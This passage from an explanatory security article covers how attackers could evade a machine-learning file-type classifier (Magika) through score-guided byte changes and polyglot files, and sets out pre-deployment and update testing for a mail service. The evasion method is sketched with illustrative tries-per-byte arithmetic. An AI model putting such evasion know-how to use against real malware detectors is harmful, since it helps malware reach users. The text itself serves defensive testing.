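They also point out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best instead of using gradients. This can be quick. In the earlier example of a detector that reads 1,536 bytes but depends on only 20, picking five useful bytes at once would take billions of tries, but someone who can see the scores can look for them one at a time. If any new value at a useful position lowers the score, finding the first takes an average of 1,536 / 20, or about 77 tries, and the next takes 1,536 / 19, or about 81. Finding all five takes about 430 tries, which is less than three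 seconds at Magika's speed. So a classifier that fails after five changed bytes may not be safe from real attackers, even if they never compute a gradient.

Attackers evade detectors in practice. In *Why do so?*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues analysed questionnaire answers from 139 people who work with AI in industry and found evidence that others had circumvented their systems. For file types, the best field evidence is the survey of polyglots by Koch and colleagues. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) reports the same 15 attacks and attributes some of them to two well-known advanced persistent threats, security firms' term for organised attackers who pursue their targets over long periods. These groups used polyglots to get past detection.

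Crude disguises seem to be a present threat, and calculated byte changes a possible one. With the invented rates above, this favours using a classifier to route files, but not letting it alone decide whether a file is scanned. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks, mostly from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue, and argues that measures outside machine learning can largely deal with many of them. For evasion, it suggests restricting what a model's predictions may decide and auditing those predictions. A mail service could let the classifier's label add a scan but never cancel one that the rules or the extension call for. When users or later scans catch malware, the service could also check which label the file received on arrival. This gives a lower limit on p, since it misses malware that nobody caught.

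### Checks before deployment and after each update

According to a disclaimer on its project page, Magika is not an official Google product, Google does not support it, and it comes with no warranty of fitness for a particular purpose. Anyone who deploys the public model therefore has to test it and repeat the tests with each new version.

The tester should score ordinary and altered files separately, because a single average would hide poor accuracy on altered files. If 1% of the test files were altered, a detector that got 99% of ordinary files and 10% of altered ones right would still score 98.1%. The tester should use files from the service's own traffic, including known malware, and record how many reach the right scanner.

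**The routing table needs checking as well as the labels.** Magika 1.0 separates TypeScript from JavaScript, so a service whose scanning rule covers only JavaScript would stop scanning TypeScript files after the update, even if every label was correct. Signature tools cause the same problem. According to Google's Magika paper, `file` once dropped the word "text" from its description of Node.js scripts without notice, which could break any program that looked for the full phrase.

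**Uncertain labels need a safe default.** In an editor, plain text is a harmless fallback. In a mail service, "Unknown binary data" should lead to more scanning or to quarantine, and the file should never be delivered unscanned. The example output on Google's project page lists the model's best guess separately from the final label that Magika returns. If a script scores 0.60 for JavaScript and falls below the threshold, the service can still use that guess to send it to the JavaScript scanner. The default won't catch a confident mistake, so it can't replace the other checks.

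**Retest old attacks, then search for new ones.** The tester should keep every altered file that has fooled an earlier version and run it through the new one. Passing this retest isn't enough, as an invented test of 500 malicious scripts shows:

| Scripts tested | Misrouted by version in use | Misrouted by new version |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 6 | 4 |
| Altered to fool the version in use | 450 | 30 |
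| Altered again to fool the new version | not tested | 440 |

The third row shows that an attacker who downloads the new model can do almost as much damage as before, even though the second row suggests that the update has nearly solved the problem. The new search should start from the new model's parameters and include the rules and the extension check if the service relies on them, because a real attacker would try to fool those too.
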